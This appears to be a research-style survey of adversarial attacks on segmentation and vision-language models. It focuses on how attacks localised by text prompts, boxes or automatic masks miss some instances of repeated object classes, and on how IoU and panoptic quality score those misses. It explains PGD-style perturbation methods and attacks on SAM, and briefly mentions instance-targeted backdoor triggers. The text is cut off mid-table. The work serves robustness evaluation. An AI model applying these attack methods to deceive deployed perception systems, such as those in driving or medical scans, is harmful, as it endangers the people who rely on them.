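# Instance-level localisation in adversarial attacks on scenes with repeated object classes

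## How attacks on segmentation models work, and what it means to miss an instance

Image segmentation, used in autonomous driving and medical scan analysis, divides an image into regions and identifies what each region shows. An adversarial attack on a segmentation model is a small, deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model mislabel objects or miss them. When an image contains several objects of the same kind, an attack may remove one of them from the model's output and leave the others unchanged.

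Images like that are common. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) counted an average of 11.8 vehicles and 7.0 people per image in their finely annotated street scenes. They recorded the scenes mainly in German cities, and researchers still use them to test attacks. KITTI, an earlier driving dataset with quieter suburban traffic, averages 4.1 vehicles per image.

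### What the models output

A street scene might contain five cars, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with car 2 partly hiding car 3. "Car" is a class, meaning a category of object or surface, and each of the five cars is an instance of it. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) divide classes into countable "things" and uncountable "stuff", such as road or sky. The problem of missed instances concerns things.

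A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class label. In its map of the street, the pixels of all five cars are labelled "car". Cars 2 and 3 merge into a single patch, and the map doesn't show that there are five cars rather than four. An instance segmentation model produces a separate mask for each object, with a class and usually a confidence score, so its output for the same street has five car masks.

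A promptable model segments whatever a user points at. The best-known examples are Meta's Segment Anything Models (SAM). As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3*, these models originally returned one object per click, box or mask. A click on car 4 returns only that car's mask, so segmenting all five cars takes five clicks. SAM 3 added concept segmentation, which returns a mask for every instance that matches a short phrase, such as "car".

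An attacker's possible goals depend on the kind of output the model produces. Against a semantic model, the attacker can try to change "car" to "road". A SAM mask has no class label to falsify, so *Attack-SAM* (2023), an early attack on the first SAM model, tries to remove the mask instead. SAM computes a value for each pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the value is positive. The attack lowers these values until they are negative across the whole target area.

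### Perturbations, budgets and the standard attack

The original image $x$ has pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, an array of the same size, to get the attacked image $x' = x + \delta$. A budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common choice, each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

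Within that budget the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that makes the model most wrong. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test for image classifiers. PGD repeats a single update, which Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, write for segmentation as

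$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the attacked image after $t$ steps, and $y$ is the correct label map. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss and the rate at which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. $\mathcal{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) uses a typical configuration of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and 20 steps. At that step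 size, a value that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit in four steps.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute this gradient exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Transfer attacks can be much weaker. When Park and colleagues ran PGD on PSPNet, a convolutional semantic segmentation network, its score on Cityscapes fell from 64.6 to 1.8 per cent mIoU (the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes). The same perturbed images lowered the score of Mask2Former, a transformer-based model, only from 68.2 to 59.7 per cent.

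The loss determines which parts of the output the attack works on. For a classifier, it concerns one label per image. For segmentation, it is normally an average over all pixels, and *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) puts the number of predictions to overturn at 100,000 or more. The usual per-pixel loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Because this loss has no upper limit, pixels that the attack has already flipped can keep raising the average and outweigh, in the gradient, the pixels that the model still labels correctly.

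Researchers have dealt with this by reweighting the pixels. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with all the weight on correctly labelled pixels and moves towards equal weights as the attack proceeds. Gu, Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring the flipped pixels throughout works badly because some of them flip back. Matyasko and colleagues multiply each pixel's gradient by a power of $p$ and vary the power during the run. On the Pascal VOC dataset, against a model trained with attacked images, an attack using plain cross-entropy with a budget of 12/255 and 300 steps left 53.1 per cent of pixels correct. An otherwise identical attack using their reweighted loss left 30.7 per cent correct.

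A pixel average also weights each car by its area. If car 1 fills 40,000 pixels and car 5, far down the road, fills 400, car 1 has a hundred times the weight. This difference in weight has no effect at pixels that influence only car 5, because the sign function gives them a full step however small their gradient is. At pixels that influence both cars, car 1 usually determines the direction of the step.

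Still, an attack with every advantage can leave very few pixels correctly labelled. On an undefended PSPNet, Matyasko and colleagues cut pixel accuracy on Cityscapes from 95.3 to 7.2 per cent with a perturbation limit of a quarter of one brightness step, and to 0.0 per cent with a limit of one full step. They had the model's gradients, could change every pixel and counted every pixel in the loss. Under those conditions, few, if any, cars can remain correctly labelled. The model is likely to label some cars correctly when one of the conditions isn't met, or when it has a working defence.

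### Confining the change to a region

Many attackers cannot or do not want to change the whole image. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, write the restricted attack with a mask:

$$x' = x + M \cdot \delta.$$

$M$ has one entry per pixel, equal to 1 where the attacker may change the pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the dot stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pixels marked 1 form the support region. PGD runs as before. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is $M$ times the gradient with respect to the image, so it is zero outside the support region and PGD leaves $\delta$ unchanged there. If $M$ is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the ordinary attack.

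Nakka and Salzmann use a separate mask, $F$, for the pixels whose predictions the attacker wants to change. With $\ell_i$ for the loss at pixel $i$, measured against the label that the model gave to the clean image, their untargeted attack amounts to

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{i:\,F_i=1} \ell_i(x + M\cdot\delta)\; -\; \sum_{i:\,F_i=0} \ell_i(x + M\cdot\delta).$$

The objective rises when the model's labels change inside $F$ and falls when they change anywhere else. $M$ and $F$ need not overlap. In one experiment on Cityscapes, the two researchers set $F$ to the moving objects, such as cars and pedestrians, and restricted $M$ to background at least 100 pixels away from them. They used a version of the objective that pushes each targeted pixel towards a chosen background label. PSPNet gave that label to 60 per cent of the targeted pixels. An older fully convolutional network, which uses much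 less of the surrounding image for each prediction, gave it to none. Across their experiments, pixels outside $F$ kept their original label more than 98 per cent of the time. In attacks of this kind, those pixels include the perturbed background.

### Three sets of instances

For a class with several instances, it follows that "the cars under attack" can mean three different things:

- the *perturbed* cars, whose pixels lie at least partly in the support region;
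- the *named* cars, whose predictions the objective is built to change;
- the *broken* cars, which the model segmented correctly in the clean image and no longer does.

The attacker chooses which cars to perturb and which to name. Which cars the model gets wrong also depends on the model itself, and finding them requires running it on $x'$. The table shows four attacks on the five-car street, with outcomes invented for illustration.

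| Attack | Perturbed | Named | Broken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change car 2 to hide car 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/5 |
| Change car 2 to hide every car | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 2/5 |
| Change a stretch of road to hide every car | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/5 |
| Change the whole image to hide car 4 and keep the rest | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 1/5 |

An attack may hide only car 2 because the attacker intended it, or because the localiser, the model or rule that locates the attack's target, returned only that car. In the second case, an attacker who wants the street to look empty will write an objective that leaves out the other four cars. The objective in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) is deliberately this narrow. The attacker draws a rectangle over one chosen object, and the attack minimises the expected area of the mask that SAM returns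 for a click at a random point inside the rectangle. If the rectangle is around car 2, the objective does not include clicks on car 5.

Changing car 2 to hide every car has the opposite problem. All five cars are in the loss, but the attacker can alter only one of them. Car 3 is adjacent, so it may be hidden too. Whether car 5 is hidden depends on the network's effective receptive field, which is how far it carries information across the image. Park and colleagues found that the internal features of one car closely match those of other cars in the same scene. This suggests only that the network would respond alike to similar changes in two cars' pixels. Since the attacker hasn't changed car 5's pixels, the finding doesn't show that car 5 would be hidden along with car 2.

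### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a class's instances in an image whose segmentation the attack breaks. If the model segments $n$ cars correctly in the clean image and the attack breaks $b$ of those segmentations, coverage is $b/n$. Cars that the model did not segment correctly in the clean image are excluded from both counts, because the attack can't break a segmentation that was already wrong.

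The definition needs a test for "broken", since an output can change without failing. Kirillov and colleagues count a predicted segment as a match for a real object only if the intersection of the two, divided by their union, exceeds 0.5. By this rule, a car is broken if it had a match before the attack and no predicted car mask matches it afterwards. Suppose car 1 covers 10,000 pixels. If the attack shrinks its mask to 6,000 of them, the ratio is 0.6 and the car still has a match. At 4,000, the ratio is 0.4 and the car is broken. The cut-off is a convention, and a stricter one would give higher coverage for the same attack.

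Semantic models need a small adjustment because they don't output a separate mask for each object. If a patch of road is wrongly labelled "car", the tester can't tell which car it belongs to. A workable substitute is to look only inside each car's true outline and count the car as missed when half or fewer of its pixels are still labelled "car". This requires a dataset with instance annotations, which Cityscapes has for vehicles and people. For a promptable model, the tester can click on each car in turn and compare the returned mask with the car's true outline.

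Low coverage is a failure only if the attack was meant to affect more instances. The attack on car 2 alone and the attack on car 4 alone both score one fifth, but the second does exactly what it was meant to do. Some attackers want to affect only certain instances. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of these attacks, describes a version that makes the model mislabel only the instances carrying the trigger. The model labels the others normally, which makes the attack harder to notice. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with the list of instances named in the attack's objective.

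The cars that disappear in an attack may not match the cars the attacker wants to hide, which raises three questions. Why do some instances of a class survive an attack that removes others? How much does their survival weaken the attack, both by its own measure of success and in its effect on the system that uses the segmentation? What would an attack or a robustness test need to reach every instance, or exactly one? No published study appears to have measured coverage directly for region-confined attacks on segmentation models. The closest controlled experiments concern face detection, where the model draws boxes around faces instead of labelling pixels.

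## Attacks that take their target region from a text prompt, a click or an automatic mask

An attacker who wants to hide or relabel an object has to specify where it is. Drawing an exact outline by hand takes time, so four attacks published in 2024 and 2025 use quicker localisers: a word, a box drawn around the object, or the masks that a segmentation model produces automatically. Each attack may change every pixel of the image, within the budget, so every instance is perturbed. The localiser determines only which outputs or internal features enter the loss, so the objective covers only the instances that the localiser found.

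### A phrase turned into a mask

Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, attacked vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They wanted a model to mistake one object for another and still answer sensibly about the rest of the scene. In one of their examples, the model should take a stop sign for a 50 mph speed-limit sign. The attack has three stages:

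1. CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that accepts text, receives the image and the phrase "stop sign" and returns a mask.
2. An inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures, replaces the masked area with a 50 mph sign.
3. An optimiser looks for a faint perturbation that gives the original image the same internal features as the edited one.

With $E$ for the model's image encoder, the third stage solves

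$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x_{\text{edited}})\rVert .$$

The encoder produces a feature vector for each small square patch of the image. The comparison covers every patch, including those far from the sign.

Suppose a junction has two stop signs and CLIPSeg masks only the nearer one. The edited image then contains one speed-limit sign and one stop sign. A perturbation that made the second sign look like something else would move its features away from the target and raise the loss, so the attack favours perturbations that preserve the sign CLIPSeg missed. If CLIPSeg masks both signs, the inpainting model fills both gaps from the same phrase and will probably put a speed-limit sign in each. Both outcomes follow from the formula, but Jang and colleagues did not report on either.

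Which outcome occurs depends on CLIPSeg. Lüddecke and Ecker (2021), in *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts*, built it by adding a small decoder to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each phrase, CLIPSeg produces one map that scores every pixel, and a cut-off, normally 0.5, turns the scores into a mask. The phrases in its training data can match several objects, so a correct mask for "stop sign" covers every stop sign in view. Lüddecke and Ecker caution that the best cut-off can be far from 0.5 if a phrase is more or less likely to match something than it was in training. The cut-off alone can remove an instance with a middling score from the mask.

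CLIPSeg's masks are not always good. *ISCUTE* (Kozlovsky, Joglekar and Di Castro, 2024) combines CLIPSeg with SAM to find cables for industrial robots, and gives the quality of CLIPSeg's masks as one limit on the system's accuracy. The system's CLIPSeg features form a 22 × 22 grid. In a photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell would cover about 87 by 49 pixels, and a distant road sign can be much smaller. Other segmentation methods built on CLIP are known to miss such objects. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) lists small and far-away objects in Cityscapes among its failures. *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2024) shows a distant traffic sign that the method missed, and attributes this to the limited resolution and the training of CLIP's image encoder. Objects of one class in a street usually stand at different distances, so the far ones are the most likely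 to be missing from the mask.

To test the attack, Jang and colleagues assembled 100 natural images and 1,001 questions about them. For 502 questions the answer should stay the same after the attack, and for 499 it should change. They used a model's reply to the edited image as the desired answer. An answer given after the attack scored 1 if it was at least as close to that reply as to the reply for the original image, and 0 otherwise.

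The full method scored 0.768 against LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, with a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. This score measures closeness by word overlap and takes a majority vote over reference answers from five models. An older attack, which steers the image's overall features towards the target phrase, scored 0.607. The new attack scored 0.625 when it used the older attack's optimiser, so most of the gain came from the better optimiser rather than the localised edit.

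The scoring would also fail to detect a missed sign. If the edited image still contains a stop sign, the reference answers can mention it too, so an attacked image that keeps the sign doesn't score lower. Jang and colleagues don't report how many of their 100 images contain a repeated class. They also don't list missed instances among their limitations, which are that they didn't test defences and covered only models with separate image and text encoders.

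SAM 3, which is newer than CLIPSeg, returns a separate mask for each sign, so an attacker could choose which signs to edit.

### A word and a similarity threshold

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, also attack vision-language models, for example to make a model describe a dog as a cat, but they locate the dog inside the image encoder instead of using a mask. The encoder is a transformer, which represents each image patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer the tokens exchange vectors called values, so a token on the dog's back comes to carry information about the lawn and the fence as well.

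Nie and colleagues found that the values in the last layer reflect the content of their own patch better than the finished tokens do. In one sample image, the highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.28 for the values and 0.22 for the finished tokens. They therefore attack the values, after one extra round of exchange meant to sharpen them.

To find the dog, the attack computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the value at patch $i$ and the word "dog". It then sets a threshold halfway between the highest and the lowest similarity in the image and keeps the patches above it:

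$$\tau=\tfrac12\left(\max_i s_i+\min_i s_i\right),\qquad \mathcal{I}=\{\,i : s_i>\tau\,\}.$$

Only the selected patches count in the loss. The attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\bigl[s_i(\text{cat})-s_i(\text{dog})\bigr],$$

added up over several substitute models, because this is a transfer attack.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, one in full view and one small and half-hidden behind a bench. In this illustrative case, the best patch on the first dog has a similarity of 0.28, and the least dog-like patch in the image has 0.05. The threshold is (0.28 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.165. If the best patch on the second dog reaches only 0.15, no part of that dog passes the threshold, and the loss has no term that would turn it into a cat.

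The second dog can be in or out for reasons that have nothing to do with the second dog:

| Situation | Highest | Lowest | Threshold | Second dog, at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.165 | out |
| The background has a patch even less like a dog | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.145 | in |
| The first dog is less distinct | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.135 | in |
| The attack has already weakened the first dog | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | in |

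The last row is possible because the attack recomputes the threshold at every step. As it pushes the first dog's similarity down, the threshold falls too, and the second dog may enter the loss partway through. Each step also works on a random crop of the image, and a crop that cuts off the first dog makes the second one the best match. The main version also uses three substitute models, each with its own threshold. So a dog that the rule leaves out at the start gets less of the optimisation, but the attack may still succeed against it within the 200 steps. Nie and colleagues don't report how the set of selected patches changes during a run.

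The attack can also target too many objects when an image contains two clear dogs. If their best patches score 0.28 and 0.26, both pass the threshold of 0.165, and the attack tries to turn both into cats. An attacker can't use the word "dog" to select only the one on the left. A longer phrase might help if the dogs look different. CLIPSeg's training phrases include attributes and relationships, and *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* shows a better mask for "Skiing Person" than for "Person". But two similar dogs side by side would still fit the same description.

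The tests by Nie and colleagues avoided this choice. They took 300 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and had GPT-4o name the most dominant object in each, suggest a replacement and write three questions. If several objects competed, GPT-4o was to pick the largest or most striking one. Answers scored 1 for a successful substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for questions over four target models, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier attack. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the caption score was between 0.42 and 0.47 on three open models. Among commercial models, the caption score was 0.534 on GPT-5 and 0.263 on Claude 4.

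These scores depend a good deal on locating the object. Without the selection step, the score for questions put to DeepSeek-VL, one of the open models, fell from 0.636 to 0.463. Dropping the threshold so that every dog is included would therefore lower the score, at least on images where it depends on one main object.

Some test images did contain repeated classes. The scored examples that Nie and colleagues show include a bunch of bananas, a pair of plush toys and a group of elephants. The attack on the banana image was meant to turn the bananas into apples, and the model's caption described a cut apple with a small insect inside. But when asked what fruit was grouped on the table, the model answered that there were several bananas.

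The attack may have missed some of the bananas, or it may have affected the whole bunch and the model answered the two prompts differently. A text reply doesn't show which objects the model based it on. Nie and colleagues don't describe this as a case of missed instances, and they give no count of such cases.

### A box around one object

A box can specify one dog in a scene with several, which the word "dog" can't do alone. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* hides a boxed object from SAM. Its attack uses an evenly spaced grid of clicks to approximate a click at a random point in the box. For each click, it pushes SAM's output pixel values down towards −10, then averages the result over the grid. The loss doesn't account for a second dog outside the box, just as it didn't account for car 5.

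The tests used 200 images from SA-1B, the dataset that Meta released with the first SAM. The box was a third of the image's width and a third of its height. The tester clicked a random point inside it and measured the overlap between the masks before and after the attack. With full access to the model and a budget of 2/255, the average overlap was 2.99 per cent, compared with 20.56 per cent for a version of the earlier Attack-SAM aimed only at the centre of the box. When the perturbation was transferred from the smallest SAM to the largest at 8/255, the basic attack left an overlap of 40.75 per cent. A variant that randomly alters the image's frequencies during optimisation reduced this to 9.34 per cent.

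According to the caption of the paper's opening figure, the attack doesn't affect regions outside the box. The experiments can't confirm this, because every test click fell inside the box. The perturbation covers the whole image, and the loss, unlike Nakka and Salzmann's, has no term that protects other masks. A click on the second dog may well return a good mask, but the attack could also damage that mask by accident.

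A rectangle can also include part of another object. If the second dog's head reaches into a corner of the box, some of the grid clicks may land on it, and the attack tries to suppress those masks too. The test boxes covered a fixed share of the image, so one box could hold several objects or only part of one. The experiments didn't record classes, so the number of images with a repeated class is unknown. The closest result to a missed target came from a trial on a public SAM service, where clicks at some points in the box still worked. The attack only partly succeeded within the chosen region, and the result doesn't show whether it affected a second object.

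A more recent attack on vision-language models, *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026), also uses boxes, which it takes from the dataset's annotations. It aims to remove an object from the model's description without making the model invent something in its place. The loss makes the features inside the box resemble the background, defined as every token outside the box, while a preservation term keeps the background's own features as they were. A second dog without a box counts as background, so the preservation term preserves its features too.

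It may protect the first dog too. One part of the loss rebuilds each token inside the box as a weighted mix of background tokens and penalises the difference between the token and the mix. For a token $z_i$ inside the box and a background token $z_j$, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/0.07)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i\cdot z_k/0.07)},$$

where the sum runs over all background tokens. The most similar background tokens get by far the largest weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a token on the first dog has a product of 0.9 with a token on the second dog and of 0.5 with a token on the grass. The dog token then gets $\exp(0.4/0.07)$, or about 300, times the weight of the grass token. The first dog is already close to a mix of this kind, so this part of the loss gives it little reason to change. Another part, which matches the average and the spread of the features, would still push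 it towards the background as a whole. This is a deduction from the formula, and Guesmi and Shafique did not test it.

The method accepts several boxes, so an attacker who boxes every dog avoids the problem. Guesmi and Shafique count an attack as successful when the object's name disappears from the caption. By this measure, they concealed the object in 92 to 98 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images, depending on the model. On COCO, which they chose partly for its crowded scenes, the rate was 89 to 95 per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their perturbation budget of 0.2 equals 51/255, more than six times the common 8/255.

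Each COCO attack targeted one category, but Guesmi and Shafique don't report how many instances that category had or whether all of them had boxes. Repeated objects or other features of crowded scenes could explain part of the lower COCO result.

The paper lists three kinds of failure. A small object may turn into something related, as when a tie becomes part of the clothing. Some models divide images into tokens that fit the boxes poorly. Repeated yes-or-no questions may still reveal the hidden object. The paper neither lists nor measures the case where a second instance of the same class stays visible.

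### Masks without classes

*Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) takes its target regions from SAM's own masks. The attack runs SAM once on the clean image and collects all the masks, with no user prompt or class labels. It then uses them to build a coloured map of a wrong segmentation, treating each mask according to its size alone. The threshold is an area of 100 × 100 pixels in an image whose shorter side is 1,000 pixels. The attack cuts larger masks into blocks of that size and gives each block its own colour. It expands smaller masks over 100 rounds, but only into parts of the map that are still blank.

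In the five-car street, car 1, which has 40,000 pixels, would break up into blocks. If car 5, which has 400 pixels, is 20 pixels square and each round adds one pixel on every side, it would grow to 220 pixels square, provided that nothing else occupies the space. The attack then looks for a perturbation that moves the image's features away from the clean image's and towards the painted map's.

Repetition of a class makes no difference to this procedure. Five cars give five masks, and all of them go into the map. The attack avoids the problem of the half-hidden dog if SAM segmented that dog. But the map also includes the road, the buildings and the trees, so an attacker can't use it to remove only the cars, let alone only car 4.

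Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting and enlarging may fail to influence the segmentation when regions overlap, as in layered tissue in medical scans or semi-transparent objects. Cars that partly hide one another might cause similar difficulty, but the paper doesn't examine that case.

None of these papers counts how many instances of a repeated class survived the attack. Liu and colleagues came closest, because they scored every mask separately instead of scoring one main object. They used 1,000 images from SA-1B with 98,875 masks, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. On the version of SAM used to compute the perturbations, 72.08 per cent of the masks had an overlap of 50 per cent or less with the correct mask, compared with 43.89 per cent for the best earlier attack in their comparison. With the same perturbations, the figure was 67.38 per cent on the largest SAM and 96.91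 per cent on FastSAM.

The painted map accounts for only part of this. With the map removed but not the other components, the attack still reduced 71.59 per cent of masks to 50 per cent overlap or less, compared with 72.99 per cent for the full method in the same experiment. The map had a larger effect on how many masks the attack almost wiped out. With it, 55.60 per cent of masks fell to 10 per cent overlap or less, compared with 40.39 per cent without it. Much of the damage therefore comes from disturbing the image's features in general, and would occur even if the regions in the map were wrong.

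In the main result, 27.92 per cent of the masks stayed above 50 per cent overlap, which is about 27,600 masks, or 28 per image. The damage was very uneven, with an average overlap of 26.64 per cent and a standard deviation of 31.95. The share of surviving masks isn't a coverage figure, although the cut-off is practically the one used above to define a broken instance. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the clean images, so a mask that SAM already got wrong counts as a success for the attack. SAM's automatic masks also include wheels, windows and stretches of road as well as whole cars, and without class labels there is no way to tell how often one car's mask survived in a street where the attack had broken the others.

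## What one missed instance does to the measured success of an attack

An attack that hides four of five cars can be scored as a near-total success or a near-total failure, depending on the metric. Most of the metrics in use come from work comparing segmentation models on ordinary images. Some count pixels and others count objects, and they can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

### Counting pixels

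The usual score for a single class is intersection over union (IoU), which mIoU averages over all classes:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

For the class "car", $TP$ is the number of car pixels that the model labels "car", $FP$ is the number of other pixels that it labels "car", and $FN$ is the number of car pixels that it labels as something else.

Suppose the five-car street now has one car of 9,000 pixels near the camera and four distant cars of 250 pixels each. Before the attack, the model labels all 10,000 car pixels correctly. If the attack hides only the large car, 1,000 pixels remain correct and the IoU falls to 0.10, although four of the five cars are still labelled. If it hides only the four small cars, the IoU is still 0.90, even though this is the better result for an attacker who wants the street to look empty.

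Differences in size like this are common in real street scenes. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows a car in Cityscapes whose side mirror fills about 2,000 pixels, and another car that fills only about 1,000. A model that misses the mirror mislabels about twice as many pixels as one that misses the whole second car.

Averaging over classes makes the effect of a single class smaller still. Researchers normally score Cityscapes on 19 classes, so erasing every car in the dataset lowers mIoU by at most 1/19, or about 5.3 points, if the other classes are unaffected. Hiding the four small cars in every copy of the example street would lower it by about half a point. The real loss is slightly larger because the hidden cars' pixels get another label, such as "road", and count as false positives for that class.

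An attack designed to lower mIoU doesn't correct for the size of individual cars. Croce and colleagues built one by giving each correctly labelled pixel a weight of $1/N_s$, where $N_s$ is the number of pixels that class $s$ has in the training set. The weights make rare classes count for more, but a large car still outweighs a small one, as it does in a plain pixel average. On Pascal VOC, with a budget of 8/255 and a model trained on attacked images, the weighted attack left a lower mIoU than the unweighted version (38.4 per cent against 40.6 per cent) but more correct pixels (77.4 per cent against 74.0 per cent).

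The creators of Cityscapes were aware of the bias towards large objects in 2016 and, as *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recounts, proposed an instance-level IoU that adjusts each pixel's contribution to the size of its object. Wang and colleagues' more recent version gives each instance its own score. As in the coverage test for semantic models, the tester counts pixels inside each car's true outline. False positives don't belong to any one car, so Wang and colleagues divide them among the cars in proportion to size. The average over the five cars is 0.80 when only the large one disappears and 0.20 when only the four small ones do. If there are no false positives and every car is either intact or gone, this average is one minus coverage.

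The score can also fall when no car disappears. If the attack leaves all five cars intact but makes the model label 2,000 pixels of road as "car", every car's score drops to 0.83.

### Counting objects

Panoptic quality (PQ) is the score that Kirillov and colleagues introduced for models that label every pixel and also separate the instances. It uses the same matching rule as the test for a broken car, an IoU above 0.5:

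$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{\sum_{\text{matched pairs}}\mathrm{IoU}}{TP+\tfrac12 FP+\tfrac12 FN}.$$

Here the counts refer to segments instead of pixels, so each segment counts equally, whatever its area. $TP$ is the number of matched pairs, $FP$ the number of predicted segments without a match, and $FN$ the number of real segments without one. A tester calculates PQ for each class and then averages the results.

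When the large car disappears, four perfect matches remain and one real car has no match, so PQ is 4/(4 + ½) = 0.89. When the four small cars disappear, PQ is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. More generally, if an attack removes a share $c$ of the cars cleanly and leaves the others perfect,

$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{1-c}{1-c/2},$$

and the attack must remove two thirds of the cars to halve the score.

*Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026), which proposes an alternative score for instance segmentation, criticises PQ for being unstable around the matching threshold. Suppose the attack shrinks the masks of the four small cars instead of removing them. Each mask still matches its car at 130 of 250 pixels, but at 120 none does, and each car then adds both an unmatched real segment and an unmatched predicted one.

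| Effect of the attack | Coverage | Class IoU | Average IoU per car | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the large car | 1/5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hides the four small cars | 4/5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Shrinks the small cars' masks to 130 pixels | 0 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shrinks the small cars' masks to 120 pixels | 4/5 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Between the last two rows, a loss of 10 pixels per car cuts PQ by two thirds. The last row also has a lower PQ than the second, where the small cars disappear completely. Measured by PQ, an attack is therefore more successful if it leaves useless fragments of a mask than if it removes the car. An attacker who wants the street to look empty would prefer removal.

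PQ is uncommon in work on attacks, but Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, used it to compare two attacks on PanopticFPN, a panoptic segmentation model, on COCO images. Their attack raised the model's classification loss with a budget of 4/255 and cut PQ to 1.5 per cent. PQ was 12.3 per cent under an earlier attack, a figure they took from the paper by Daza and colleagues that introduced that attack. Neither model had been trained to resist attacks.

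PQ for a class is the average IoU of the matched segments multiplied by recognition quality, $TP/(TP+\tfrac12FP+\tfrac12FN)$. In this comparison, recognition quality was 2.4 per cent after Li and colleagues' attack and 14.6 per cent after the earlier one. If a model predicts as many segments as there are real ones, recognition quality equals the share of real segments that have a match. On that assumption, the stronger attack left roughly one real segment in 40 matched, and the weaker one about one in seven. These figures are averages over classes that include stuff such as sky, and they count objects that the model had already missed in the clean image, so they don't measure the attacks' coverage.

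Many more objects survived when Li and colleagues trained the model on attacked images, and recognition quality under their attack was 26.1 per cent. They don't report which objects survived, but their tests on detectors give an indication. They trained a version of Faster R-CNN, a model that draws boxes around objects, on attacked images and measured its average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, by object size. Under attack, the score fell from 15.0 to 5.6 for small objects and from 40.7 to 22.2 for large ones, so large objects kept 55 per cent of their score and small ones 37 per cent. If segmentation models behave similarly, an incomplete attack on the example street is more likely to leave the large car than the four small ones, which is the case where class IoU falls least.

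### Pooling many images

Researchers usually add up the pixels of all test images before they calculate each class's IoU, so a large object in one photograph can outweigh a small object in another. Suppose one photograph contains a single car of 9,000 pixels and another contains a single car of 250 pixels. If an attack hides only the second car, the pooled IoU is 9,000/9,250, or 0.97. Averaging the IoUs of the two photographs gives 0.50.

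Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found that this choice had made some defended models look much safer than they were. They tested 22 models trained on attacked images, using Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They ran ten attacks on every image with a budget of 8/255 and kept the result of the most successful one. With $C$ classes and $N$ images, their per-image score is

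$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

Models whose training had mixed clean and attacked images in equal parts scored almost zero by every measure. When nearly every pixel is wrong, it makes no difference how the tester averages. The choice mattered for models that kept part of their accuracy:

| Model, trained only on attacked images | Pixel accuracy, clean → attacked | Pooled mIoU | Per-image mIoU |
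|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues' "small" model, Pascal VOC | 93.1 → 70.6 | 73.5 → 32.7 | 75.1 → 12.9 |
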